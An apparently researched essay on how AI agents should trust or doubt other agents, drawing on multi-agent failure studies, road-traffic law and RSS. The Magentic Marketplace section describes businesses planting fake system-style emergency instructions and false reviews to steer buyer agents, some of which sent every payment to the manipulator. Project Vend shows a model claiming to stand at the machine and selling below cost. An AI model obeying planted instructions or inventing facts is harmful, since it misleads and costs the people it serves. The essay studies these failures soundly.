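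| Games in which D was wrong | Opus | Sonnet | Observer's average suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 25% | 25% | 15% |
| **4 and 5** | 27% | 39% | 32% |
| **1 and 5** | 37% | 24% | 44% |
| **1 and 2** | 53% | 57% | 62% |
| **1, 2 and 3** | 59% | 45% | 97% |

D drew much more attention when it failed twice in a row at the start than when it failed in games 1 and 5. Opus and Sonnet did single out D after the consecutive failures, so any difference between them and the other models applies only to a single failure. The number of checks hardly changed. Opus made 2.23 per game when the failures were consecutive and 2.27 when they were separate.

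Chen argues that an agent that merely counted evidence would not do this, because both schedules contain two failures and the spread-out schedule has the more recent one. But when D is wrong in games 1 and 5, three of the nine games in the average come after only one failure, so an observer that only counts failures would also be more suspicious on average when D is wrong in games 1 and 2. Opus's five results follow the same order as this observer's, but Sonnet's don't. With ten runs per schedule, the difference may be noise.

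A stronger reaction to adjacent failures could also be justified, because a broken component tends to fail several times in a row, while isolated failures look more like slips. Using the earlier section's rates for agents that can break down and recover, the chance that D will be erratic in the next game is 77% after failures in games 1 and 2, but 52% after failures in games 1 and 5.

In the last three games, the models differed in whether early or late failures drew more checks. Opus aimed 55% of its checks at D if the two failures had come at the start, but only 39% if they had come in games 4 and 5. Chen suggests that the good opening protected D's reputation. GPT-5.1 aimed more of its checks at D when the failures had come later (92%, against 82% for early failures), and so did Gemini Pro (43% against 21%), as one would expect of agents that give more weight to recent events.

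### Dying of indecision

The models that checked least usually scored best. This table gives deaths per 100 agents in a game, calculated from Chen's survival rates and causes of death for all the versions in which D failed. Scores are in coins per agent per game.

| Model | Deaths because nobody volunteered | Deaths from a wrong password | Score, D always right | Score, D wrong in games 1 and 2 |
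|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.1** | 10.6 | 5.0 | 3.80 | 2.87 |
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 12.3 | 4.1 | 3.39 | 2.68 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 13.6 | 3.0 | 3.08 | 2.71 |
| **GPT-5.4 mini** | 19.9 | 5.6 | 3.44 | 2.38 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 21.6 | 4.4 | 3.79 | 1.92 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 55.6 | 0.6 | 0.86 | 0.69 |

Flash agents checked the most and almost never died from a wrong password. But more than half of them still died, and 99% of those deaths happened in rounds where nobody volunteered. With a reliable D, checks cost each Flash agent about 1.9 of its 4 coins, and deaths cost another 1.2.

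The game's rules heavily favour trust. Suppose an agent with four coins has a password ready but doubts one part of it. If the password is wrong with probability *p*, volunteering immediately is worth an expected 4(1 − *p*) coins. If the agent checks first and nobody else volunteers, it has a one-in-four chance of dying that round. Otherwise it can escape with three coins in the next round, so checking is worth an expected 0.75 × 3 = 2.25 coins. Checking is better only if *p* is above about 44%. Without the random deaths, the threshold would be 25%, and it would be lower still if a wrong password killed the whole team.

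"Indecision" may also have causes other than distrust. A correct password helps every survivor equally, but only the volunteer risks dying from a wrong one, so each agent has a reason to let another go first. Three copies of the same model may all wait for each other, and would then die because they relied too much on their teammates to act. Flash may also be worse at the game.

Scores in the middle of the table depended on how often D failed. Gemini Pro almost matched GPT-5.1 when D was reliable, but lost half its score when D failed twice at the start. Sonnet scored lower than Gemini Pro when D was reliable, but lost much less when D failed twice. These comparisons are rough because Chen ran each model only five times with a reliable D and ten times with each schedule of failures. Flash scored higher when D was wrong once (1.17) than when D was always right (0.86), but this difference is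 more likely due to chance than to any benefit from an unreliable teammate.

### Teams that check too little

Unlike the agents in Chen's game, members of many language-model teams have no reason to suspect each other and no way to check by default. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) planted one faulty agent in each of six existing systems without telling the other agents. In some tests they rewrote the agent's instructions so that it would make subtle errors, and in others they inserted errors into its messages. The systems wrote code, solved maths problems, translated sentences and judged texts, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now old models.

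| Structure | How the agents communicate | Average fall in score |
|---|---|---|
| **Linear** | Each passes its work to the next | 23.7 points |
| **Flat** | All talk to each other | 10.5 points |
| **Hierarchical** | One agent oversees others that talk to each other | 5.5 points |

The ranking was the same for both models and both ways of introducing errors. The exact sizes of the falls are less certain, because the paper's conclusion gives 12.1 and 9.2 points for the hierarchical systems. Huang and colleagues think hierarchies do better because the agent at the top sees several answers to the same problem. But with only two systems of each kind, it is hard to separate the effect of structure from the effect of the faulty agent's job. The faulty agent was the only coder in one linear system, while in one hierarchical system it was one of two debaters in front of a judge.

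The healthy agents often accepted claims they could have checked. In one example, a system noticed a bug in some code but approved the same code after Huang and colleagues added a comment saying the bug had been corrected. This tactic worked on all six systems.

Obvious errors did less harm than subtle ones, and some helped. In one case, an agent noticed an inserted error and asked for a correction, and the corrected version also fixed an older error that nobody had mentioned. Raising the share of faulty lines in each message from 40% to 60% improved the results of three systems, probably because the other agents were more likely to notice the errors. An obviously erratic agent may therefore be safer to work with than one that is usually right.

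More recent work suggests that the label for a team's structure matters less than whether the final decision-maker has another source of information. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, disrupted messages between healthy agents in more than 29,000 runs. Flat teams completed 53.0% of tasks despite the faults, while hierarchical teams completed 3.2% and sequential teams 3.3%.

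This seems to contradict Huang and colleagues because the two studies use the labels "hierarchical" and "flat" differently. In the newer study, the hierarchical team had one supervisor and one worker, so the supervisor had nothing to compare the worker's message with. The flat team was a chain with an extra link that carried the worker's evidence directly to the agent making the decision. Nearly all of the flat team's advantage came from cases where a fault affected the other route. When a fault struck before the worker had produced any evidence, the extra link gave the flat team no advantage over the others.

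Zhou, Zhang and colleagues also found that 20.7% of failures gave no immediate sign of trouble. The rate was 76.2% when part of a message was missing but the rest was readable. In one run, an agent assigned to verify evidence accepted a message that lacked three required items. Changing a team's structure rescued 19% to 27% of the failed runs, whereas changing its language model rescued less than 5%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites work in which deliberately harmful content in shared files reached 60% to 80% of agents within eight handoffs.

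Researchers measuring these effects can mistake vigilance for error. In *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026), three agents planned a trip, and one had the wrong destination. If another agent warned the team, its message also contained the wrong destination, so an automated judge could count the warning as a new mistake.

### Judging a teammate by its record

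A model can avoid some of these errors by considering who is speaking as well as what they say. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, first tested whether small models did this. They gave each model the past answers of two peers, one always right and the other always wrong, and then both peers' answers to a new question. They trained the models by rewarding correct final answers.

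One test of whether the models used the record swapped the two peers' roles on the new question. A model that trusted the record should have followed the wrong peer and done much worse. In most cases, accuracy hardly changed. When the peers explained their answers, for example, one model's accuracy on maths problems fell from 86.5% to 81.1%. The models had mostly learned to judge the current answers and ignore the record.

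The models still relied heavily on what their peers said. When both peers gave wrong answers to the new question, the same model's accuracy fell to 48.7%. On coding questions, where the model saw answers without explanations, its accuracy fell from 75.7% to 12.2%.

Epistemic Context Learning makes the model consider the record separately, in two steps:

1. The model sees only its peers' past answers and writes an assessment of how reliable each peer is. It doesn't see the new question.
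2. The model sees its assessment, the new question and the peers' new answers, but no longer sees the record. It then gives its own answer.

The version that usually worked best also rewards the model for naming the most reliable peer in the first step. Keeping the steps separate is important for this reward. When Zhou, Song and colleagues gave it to a model that saw everything at once, accuracy on the maths problems fell from 73.0% to 62.2%, because the model learned to identify the reliable peer from clues in the new answers instead of from the record.

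In the main tests, a model had four peers, and in the harder version three of them gave deliberately wrong answers. On difficult science questions, Gemini 3 Pro got 90% right alone and 100% with this method. The small model Qwen 3-4B got 60% alone before any training and 67.5% after training with the method. But the test had only 40 questions, so these gains amount to four and three questions. The record is also harder to use than it sounds, because past answers aren't marked as right or wrong in the paper's printed examples, and the model has to work that out itself.

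A model that relies on its peers' track records can be badly misled when a good peer starts to fail. With the new method, Gemini 3 Flash got 97.5% of the science questions right when the peer with the best record was still reliable. When that peer answered the new question incorrectly, Gemini's accuracy fell to 35%, although it could get 90% right alone. GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell only from 85% to 75%, so some models still checked the answers for themselves.

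Five correct answers are weak evidence for so much trust. If an observer initially considered every level of accuracy equally likely, then saw a peer answer five out of five questions correctly, it would expect the peer's next answer to be right with probability 6/7, or about 86%. Working alone, Gemini 3 Flash was slightly more accurate than that. It had reason to treat the peer's answer as useful evidence, but not to abandon its own answer whenever the two disagreed.

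### When teammates make the same mistakes

Taking a majority vote among several agents doesn't remove the need to judge them, because their errors may share a cause. If three agents each answer a yes-or-no question wrongly 10% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. If instead half of each agent's errors come from a common cause, such as a misleading document, that makes all three wrong at once, the majority is wrong about 5.8% of the time. Adding more agents can't bring this below 5% if the common cause affects them too.

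Voting can also let weak agents overrule a strong one. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) had three models read official web pages and list the hazard statements for nine chemicals. On the harder chemicals, GPT-5-mini made no mistakes in 70 attempts, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 7 times in 69, and a small Qwen model failed 30 times in 70. If the two weaker models failed independently, both would fail about 4% of the time, and they could outvote GPT-5-mini when they made the same error.

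Tunctürk and colleagues estimated a range of failure rates for each model and for a majority vote. The ranges reflect different starting assumptions. The last row uses an assumed 5% failure rate for the program that combines the answers.

| System | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|
| **Best model alone** | 0.1% to 3.6% |
| **Majority vote** | 3.6% to 6.2% |
| **Middle model alone** | 8.2% to 12.6% |
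| **Worst model alone** | 33.9% to 37.7% |
| **Majority vote with a 5% failure rate in the voting program** | 8.3% to 10.8% |

The actual vote did better than this estimate, correcting 36 of the 37 failures by single models. Its only failure came when a server error removed one model's answer, and the other two had to agree. Tunctürk and colleagues assumed shared errors in their calculations but did not observe any, and nine chemicals are too few to show how common such errors are. The experiment does show why a team should be compared with its best member. Voting was much safer than picking one of the three models blindly, but someone who already knew GPT-5-mini was the best had no clear reason to add the other two.

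Using different models makes shared errors less likely but doesn't rule them out, since the models may have been trained on the same texts or receive the same faulty input. Similarity between models can also limit how much a reliable teammate helps. Zhou, Song and colleagues found that two Gemini models gained little from consulting a reliable peer, Gemini 3 Flash, probably because its knowledge largely overlapped with theirs.

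Byzantine fault tolerance has the same weakness. It protects a group only up to a set number of faulty members, and a fault that many members share can exceed that number.

### What suspicion costs

Whether a team should be more suspicious depends on the drawbacks of checking and the damage from a missed error. In a linear coding team, Huang and colleagues tried telling every agent to challenge the others' work, and adding an inspector that corrected messages. These checks barely reduced accuracy. The table gives the percentage of coding problems solved.

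| Errors introduced | No extra checking | Agents challenge each other | Inspector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 76.2 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| **Agent with faulty instructions** | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| **Errors inserted into messages** | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 |

Using both methods recovered 96.4% of what the team lost to the agent with faulty instructions. When no agent was faulty, asking the agents to challenge each other lowered the score by only 1.6 points. These agents would have been wrong to do what Chen's best players did and drop their suspicion after a few good answers. But no agent died while waiting for an inspection, and the scores leave out the money and time spent on the extra messages.

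In *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals*, Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues (2026) estimate the overhead for a commercial system built by their employer, Isotopes AI. Separate critics can veto a plan, a piece of code or a result, and the agents use models from several providers so that they are less likely to share the same weaknesses. In 522 sessions with real users, the overhead was 38.6%, and the company says the system caught over 90% of errors before users saw them.

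If that overhead is a financial cost and the system catches 90% of errors, the critics save more than they cost when the average damage from errors per session exceeds about 43% of a session's basic cost. If one session in ten would contain an error, the average error would have to cost more than about 4.3 times that basic cost.

A veto, unlike a vote, also lets one critic that notices a problem stop the work even if every other agent has missed it. But one erratic critic can stop good work too. If five critics each independently reject 5% of good work by mistake, about 23% of it will fail on the first attempt. A team that relies on vetoes therefore needs a record of its critics' mistakes too, and some way to overrule a critic that rejects almost everything.

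## The assumption in deployed systems

On an ordinary journey, a driver relies on many strangers and knows nothing about most of them. Austrian law states how far drivers may do this. As the legal database JUSLINE gives it in *§ 3 StVO 1960*, the road traffic code requires everyone to be careful and considerate, but also lets each road user trust that the others will obey the traffic rules. Lawyers call this the principle of trust. The code makes exceptions for:

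- children
- people with a visual impairment who carry a white cane or wear a yellow armband
- people with an obvious physical impairment
- anyone whose conspicuous behaviour shows that they can't recognise the dangers of traffic, or can't act on what they recognise

Drivers must slow down and be ready to brake around these people to avoid endangering them. The code therefore contains a default of trust, grounds for withdrawing it, and a fallback of extra caution. A driver must not rely on a child to follow the rules, whatever the child is doing, but can trust an ordinary adult to follow them until the adult behaves strangely.

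Drivers may assume that others obey the rules, which is different from assuming that others are minimally rational. Someone who runs a red light to catch a train may be acting rationally, and someone who irrationally circles a roundabout for an hour may be breaking no rule. The exception for strange behaviour is closer to minimal rationality, because it concerns people who don't understand a danger or don't act on what they understand.

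### When a driver must stop trusting

Austria's Supreme Court, the OGH, held in 1962 that the principle protects only drivers who were careful themselves, so a speeding driver can't use it as an excuse. In 1963, the court added that trust ends when the other road user creates a danger. But it held in 1992 that a driver who has seen someone break one rule doesn't have to expect further violations.

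These rulings are compatible if responding to a danger is separate from predicting what the other driver will do next. A driver must react when another car swerves into his lane, but he needn't assume that it will also run the next red light. As in the earlier worked example, one bad move is weak evidence that an agent is unsound when sound agents often make mistakes. Most drivers break a rule now and then, so the court's leniency makes sense.

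The court assumes the opposite about children. Nobody may rely on them to follow the rules, even once they have started school, and a driver approaching children at the roadside must slow almost to walking pace. The OGH (1970) considered 40 km/h too fast. At that speed, a car travels 11 metres in the second a driver might need to react, compared with less than 2 metres at walking pace.

This exception has limits, since otherwise nobody could drive through a town at a normal speed. The OGH (1974) applied it only where children are likely to use the road. In another ruling that year, the OGH decided that drivers don't generally have to expect a child to leap out of a hedge or doorway. It qualified this in 1977 for a driver who knew that several children were in the farmyard he was approaching. The OGH (1994) described the whole principle as a form of "permitted risk", meaning that drivers may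 lawfully ignore some possible dangers even though this will occasionally lead to accidents.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A self-driving car needs a version of this principle that a computer can apply. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, at the technology company Mobileye, proposed one called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017).

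"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" casts doubt on whether test drives alone can show a car to be safe. In the United States, an hour of human driving carries about a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal accident. To show that a self-driving car is a thousand times safer, a company would have to drive it for about 30 billion miles, and start again after any change to the planning software. Assuming the worst about other drivers doesn't work either. A car with others ahead, behind and on both sides can't stop all of them from hitting it, so a car that had to guarantee absolute safety could never leave the car park.

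RSS instead requires a car to allow for reasonable mistakes by others and never to cause an accident itself. It turns five rules into mathematics:

1. Don't run into the car in front.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Don't take the right of way if others haven't given it.
4. Take care where you can't see far.
5. Prevent any accident that you can prevent without causing another.

For the first rule, the car needs to know how much distance to keep. Let *v* be the speed of the rear car and *u* the speed of the front car. The rear car takes a time *ρ* to respond, accelerates by at most *a* during that time, and then brakes by at least *b*. It assumes that the front car brakes by at most *B*. The minimum safe distance is

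*vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) − *u*²/(2*B*),

or zero if this is negative. The first three terms give the furthest the rear car could travel before it stops, and the last gives the shortest distance in which the front car could stop.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The rear car takes 1 second to respond, may accelerate at 2 m/s² in that second, and then brakes at 5 m/s². If the front car brakes at no more than 10 m/s², the safe distance is 20 + 1 + 48.4 − 20 = 49.4 metres. The table shows how this distance depends on what the rear car assumes.

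| Hardest braking assumed of the front car | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| **6 m/s²** | 36.1 m |
| **8 m/s²** | 44.4 m |
| **10 m/s²** | 49.4 m |
| **No limit** | 69.4 m |

With no limit on how hard the car in front might brake, the rear car has to treat it as if it were already standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that traffic couldn't flow normally if everyone drove like this.

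Whenever the distance becomes unsafe, the rear car has to start braking within the response time and continue until the distance is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car which always does this will never hit the one in front, provided the front car stays within the assumed limit and doesn't reverse. If all road users kept to the assumptions and responded properly, there would be no accidents.

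RSS assumes that the front driver won't brake harder than a set limit, but it assumes nothing about what that driver wants or believes. The driver could be careful, drunk or trying to cause a crash. As in the maximin play described earlier, the car prepares for the worst case, but only within set bounds. RSS therefore assumes less than minimal rationality does about other drivers' minds, but more about their physical behavior.

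It also means the car doesn't have to reason about what everyone else expects. The car works out its response to each vehicle separately and obeys the strictest requirement. Adding even a small courtesy, such as speeding up when another car approaches fast from behind, could make this method fail, because the car might have to accelerate for one vehicle and brake for another at the same time.

### When another driver exceeds the limit

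Suppose the rear car assumes a limit of 8 m/s² and follows at 44.4 metres, but the front car brakes at 10 m/s². The front car then stops in 5 metres less than the rear car allowed for. If the rear car accelerates for the whole second and then brakes at only 5 m/s², it hits the front car at about 25 km/h, even though it did everything RSS requires.

But if it merely holds its speed during that second, braking at 4.6 m/s² is enough to avoid a collision. Once one assumption is breached, the proof no longer rules out an accident, but an accident doesn't always follow, because the other assumptions may have been more pessimistic than necessary.

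*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a more rigorous proof that RSS prevents collisions along the direction of travel, using KeYmaera X, a program for proving theorems about moving systems. The paper also describes turning the verified model into code to test it in a simulator and look for disagreements. A better proof can remove mistakes in the reasoning from the assumptions, but it can't show that real drivers stay within the assumed limits.

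### What drivers can reasonably foresee

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set these limits, since they determine what any driver, human or robotic, may assume about others. An overview by the IEEE (2022), a professional body for engineers, found only two examples in existing regulations. German rules let a car assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s². United Nations rules on automated lane keeping classify any braking by the system above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre. (The first worked distance uses these two numbers.)

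In April 2022, the IEEE published IEEE 2846, a standard on what developers of automated vehicles must assume about other road users. Developers must consider any behaviour that is "reasonably foreseeable", which the standard defines as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". When their vehicle is following another, they must assume some limit on how hard the one in front may brake. When it is driving alongside another, they must assume limits on the other vehicle's sideways speed and acceleration and on its response time.

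The standard also covers people who break the rules, such as a pedestrian who crosses against the signal or a driver who ignores a traffic light. It goes further than the Austrian principle of trust, under which a driver may assume that others will obey the rules. But courts use that principle to decide who was at fault after an accident, while engineers want to prevent the accident whoever would be to blame.

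The overview writes the limits as symbols without giving them values, and the choice of values can make a large difference. It cites studies in which pedestrians at a crossing without signals walked at 1.5 m/s on average, a jaywalker reached 4.6 m/s, and the fastest runner reached 12.4 m/s, about as fast as anyone has ever run. A pedestrian standing 3 metres from a car's path would need 2 seconds to reach it at the average speed, but only about a quarter of a second at the highest. At 50 km/h, the car would travel 28 metres in the first case and 3.4 metres in the second. A driver who always allowed for the highest speed could hardly drive past people on a pavement.

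More recent IEEE work covers how to choose these numbers and when to change them. Its 2024 guidance includes methods for updating the assumptions as a situation develops, so a car could allow for more erratic movement by a cyclist who has just wobbled. The IEEE's working group has since completed a 2025 amendment to the standard, which still leaves out errors of perception and prediction. The group says the amendment does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. A car could therefore make sensible assumptions about a cyclist and still hit her because it misjudged her position.

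Accident records don't easily show whether the limits are right. A crash may come from faulty sensing rather than a bad assumption, and a long record without crashes may only mean that the roads were quiet. So the proofs support the method, but only measurements of how people move can justify any particular limit.

### A simulated market of agents

The strangers a language-model agent meets can also talk to it, and they may lie. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft, with invented customers, businesses, menus and prices, to see how agents would cope. Agents acting for customers looked for a restaurant or a contractor, questioned the businesses' agents, received offers and paid.

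A purchase counted as a success only if it met all the customer's requirements. Bansal and colleagues set the value of a success at twice the average price of the items, so an agent that paid the average price gained that amount if the purchase was suitable and lost the same amount if it wasn't. By the earlier threshold formula, buying without asking questions would be better than buying nothing if the chance of a suitable purchase were above 50%. But asking questions didn't lower the score, so an agent could do better by asking.

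When the search always returned the three most suitable businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. They did worse when they had to search for themselves, and worse still with more options. When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, the customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few of the businesses, however many they could choose from.

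Each model accepted the first offer it received between 60% and 100% of the time. Bansal and colleagues estimate that answering first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage over a slower competitor. Accepting the first offer isn't necessarily irrational, because the agent loses nothing if later offers are no better. But an agent that never compares offers can't know whether they are better, and a business that expects this behaviour will try to answer faster before it tries to improve its prices.

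### Lying businesses

To test manipulation, Bansal and colleagues changed how some businesses described themselves. Some claimed awards they hadn't won or quoted invented reviews, and others warned of food poisoning at their competitors. The most aggressive descriptions included text that looked like an emergency instruction from the system, telling customers' agents not to contact other businesses.

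Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these manipulations. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly did too, although Gemini made some payments in response to the false emergency in the restaurant market. GPT-4o and two smaller open models, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4B, often sent every payment to the manipulator when given false instructions. The two smaller models also paid more to businesses with false awards and reviews.

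The lying businesses behaved as a minimally rational business might if lying brought in customers and had no penalty. A customer's agent that assumed they were rational should have been more suspicious, because such a business would claim an award whether or not it had won one. The agents that lost money mistakenly trusted the businesses to be honest.

One of the customers' agents, Qwen3-14b, was closer to erratic. It sometimes stopped before paying, bought things without any apparent criterion, and criticised its own actions while carrying them out. A business would have struggled to find any goal that explained the agent's purchases.

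The simulation provides little evidence about how agents withdraw or restore trust. The agents didn't learn from past purchases, so a business that cheated a customer could not lose its reputation. Bansal and colleagues recommend adding repeated encounters. All the models are from 2025 or earlier, and the large differences between them suggest the results could change quickly.

### A real shop

For Project Vend in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop with real stock and real customers in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge with some baskets and a tablet for payment. The model's instructions, quoted by Willison in *Project Vend*, were to make a profit, and included a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Anthropic nicknamed the model Claudius. It could search the web, keep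 notes, set prices and exchange messages with customers.

Claudius lost money. The Decoder reported that it sold goods below cost and gave discounts. A later Decoder article, *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, adds that staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes for a tiny fraction of their value.

These customers were also acting rationally. A discount benefits them, so a rational customer will ask for one even if they don't deserve it. Claudius could have predicted this just from the default assumption that customers are minimally rational. It needed a policy for requests that everyone has a reason to make, such as setting a minimum price or requiring proof that a customer was entitled to the discount.

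Claudius behaved more strangely than its customers did. At one point, it claimed to be standing at the vending machine and described what it was wearing. The staff could easily reject this claim because they knew a program couldn't be there, but an invented delivery date or supplier would have been much harder for them to notice.

In the second phase, newer models ran the business with better tools, including software for keeping track of customers, and the shop expanded to New York and London. It became profitable, but The Decoder reports that people could still manipulate the models. Anthropic concluded that the gap between "capable" and "completely robust" was still wide. Since the models, the tools and the size of the business all changed, the results don't show how much each change helped. Both accounts come from the company that makes the model, and the customers in the first phase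 were its own staff, who may have enjoyed testing the shopkeeper more than the public would.

### Failures between cooperating agents

Agents can also fail each other when none of them is trying to cheat. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 records of seven multi-agent systems working together on coding, mathematics or general tasks. In their tests, the systems' failure rates ranged from 41% to 86.7%. Six experts studied 150 of the records, and Cemri and colleagues used these to derive a list of 14 kinds of failure. A language model then labelled the full collection.

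Six of the 14 kinds concern the way agents work together:

| Failure | Share |
|---|---|
| **An agent's actions don't match its reasoning** | 13.2% |
| **The agents drift away from the task** | 7.4% |
| **An agent acts on a wrong assumption without asking** | 6.8% |
| **The conversation unexpectedly starts again** | 2.2% |
| **An agent ignores what another has told it** | 1.9% |
| **An agent withholds important information** | 0.85% |

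The percentages for all 14 kinds add up to about 100, so they appear to be shares of the failures, not of the runs. If so, roughly a third of the failures are between agents. But the most common of these, a mismatch between reasoning and action, can occur in a single agent. It resembles the gap between beliefs and actions that researchers have found in models playing simple games.

The smaller percentages are uncertain. On records that experts also labelled, the labelling model found 77% of the failures the experts marked, and 83% of its labels were right. Similar behaviour can also have different causes. An agent may lack a fact because another agent withheld it, or because it received the fact and then lost track of it.

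In one of the records, an agent knew what format a username had to have but didn't tell its supervisor. The supervisor kept trying to log in and failing but never asked why, even though each failure was evidence that it was missing something. If the supervisor had assumed the agent was sensible but didn't realise what the supervisor needed to know, it could have solved the problem by asking a single question.

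Another 17.3% of the failures came from missing, incomplete or incorrect checks. One system wrote a chess program and approved it because the code compiled, without testing it against the rules of chess. Adding a check against the original goal raised one coding system's success rate by 15.6%, with the same underlying model. Giving the final say to the agent acting as chief executive raised it by 9.4%. Cemri and colleagues take this as evidence that many failures come from how people design the team, although the improved systems still failed often.

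These systems mostly used models from 2024 and early 2025, but newer studies find similar problems. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) analysed 3,211 failed runs. Random samples of 50 runs contained all the broad categories of failure, but some specific kinds, such as agents flattering each other or refusing to revise a view, were extremely rare. In case studies from *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents at the end of a chain gave confident probabilities without checking whether earlier agents had found any real evidence. In another case, pressure to agree caused a group to drop a correct minority view.

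Many failures also leave an agent with nothing to react to. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that about 75% of failures in the systems it tested were silent, meaning that the system produced a plausible but unusable answer and no error message. If the same were true of a teammate that was wrong 20% of the time, the others would notice mistakes in only 5% of its work. Even if they applied Bayes' rule perfectly, they could trust it far too much unless they sometimes checked answers that looked fine.

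### What developers tell their models

Developers have begun to write down how their models should treat other agents. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to treat the agents it works with much as it would treat colleagues. Claude should brief them properly and extend reasonable good faith, but also stay somewhat guarded, raise concerns, and update its view of them based on their behavior. It may become suspicious of an agent that proves hostile. It should also refuse to go along with a group that is drifting towards harm, even if the group consists of copies of Claude.

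OpenAI's *Model Spec* focuses more on whose instructions a model should follow. It ranks OpenAI's rules above developers' instructions, and developers' instructions above users'. Quoted text, attached files and tool output have no authority by default, so a model should treat any instructions in them as information. The same applies to another agent's message if it reaches the model as tool output. A developer or user can change this by telling the model to follow instructions from a particular source.

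Anthropic's constitution makes a similar distinction. An agent can give Claude instructions if it is acting as a user or as the business deploying Claude, but not merely because it has joined the conversation. When Claude delegates work to other agents, it should also treat their answers as information rather than instructions.

Rules about authority remove only part of the danger. The false emergency message in the Microsoft market told agents not to contact other businesses and claimed that those businesses were under investigation. A model that follows either document should ignore the order, but it still has to decide whether to believe the claim.

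Anthropic's advice on colleagues is closer to a default that an agent can drop when it has reason to. But the default is mainly to assume good faith, and much of the advice concerns bad intentions. An agent that means well but keeps making foolish choices needs a different response from a hostile one, such as a clearer explanation or an easier task. Neither document specifies how many mistakes should end the default or how much good work should restore it, and the earlier calculations suggest that no single number would suit every task.

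### Identity and declared abilities

When two agents first interact, each may have only the other's description of itself. Several protocols now standardise these descriptions. Under Google's Agent2Agent protocol, for example, an agent publishes a "card" that states its name, what it can do and how to contact it. Bansal and colleagues also describe protocols from IBM and others for messages between agents, and a Google payments protocol that uses cryptographic signatures on the instructions that authorise a purchase.

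A signature can show who wrote a message and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the message is true. In the Microsoft market, every business registered with a name and its own description, and the manipulators put their false awards and instructions in that description. A signature would have made it easier to find out who was responsible, but the awards would still have been false.

Such a declaration is worthless as evidence if sound and erratic agents are equally likely to claim they can do a task. If 5% of agents are erratic, as in the earlier worked example, the chance that an agent making the claim is erratic remains 5%. If the agent instead has a certificate from an independent test that erratic agents pass only a fifth as often as sound ones, the chance falls to about 1%. Even then, the certificate covers only what the test measured, so an agent that passes a test in translation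 may still be very bad at arranging deliveries.

Identity is more useful over time, because it lets others keep a record of an agent's behavior. But if agents can freely register again under new names, those with bad records will do so, and others will have to treat every newcomer with some suspicion. A record under a stable name can also mislead, because the agent's owner can replace the underlying model overnight, and the record will still describe how the old one behaved.

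Cemri and colleagues doubt that protocols will prevent most of the failures they found between agents. Those agents already shared a system and exchanged compatible messages in ordinary language, but they failed to work out what the others needed to know. A card that lists an agent's abilities doesn't show whether the agent will ask a question when it is confused or admit a mistake.

Ability and good coordination also don't show that an agent is doing the right thing. Suppose several hundred skilled agents work together to break into another company's computers. A new agent that judged them by their skill, or by how many of them agreed, would conclude that it should trust them.
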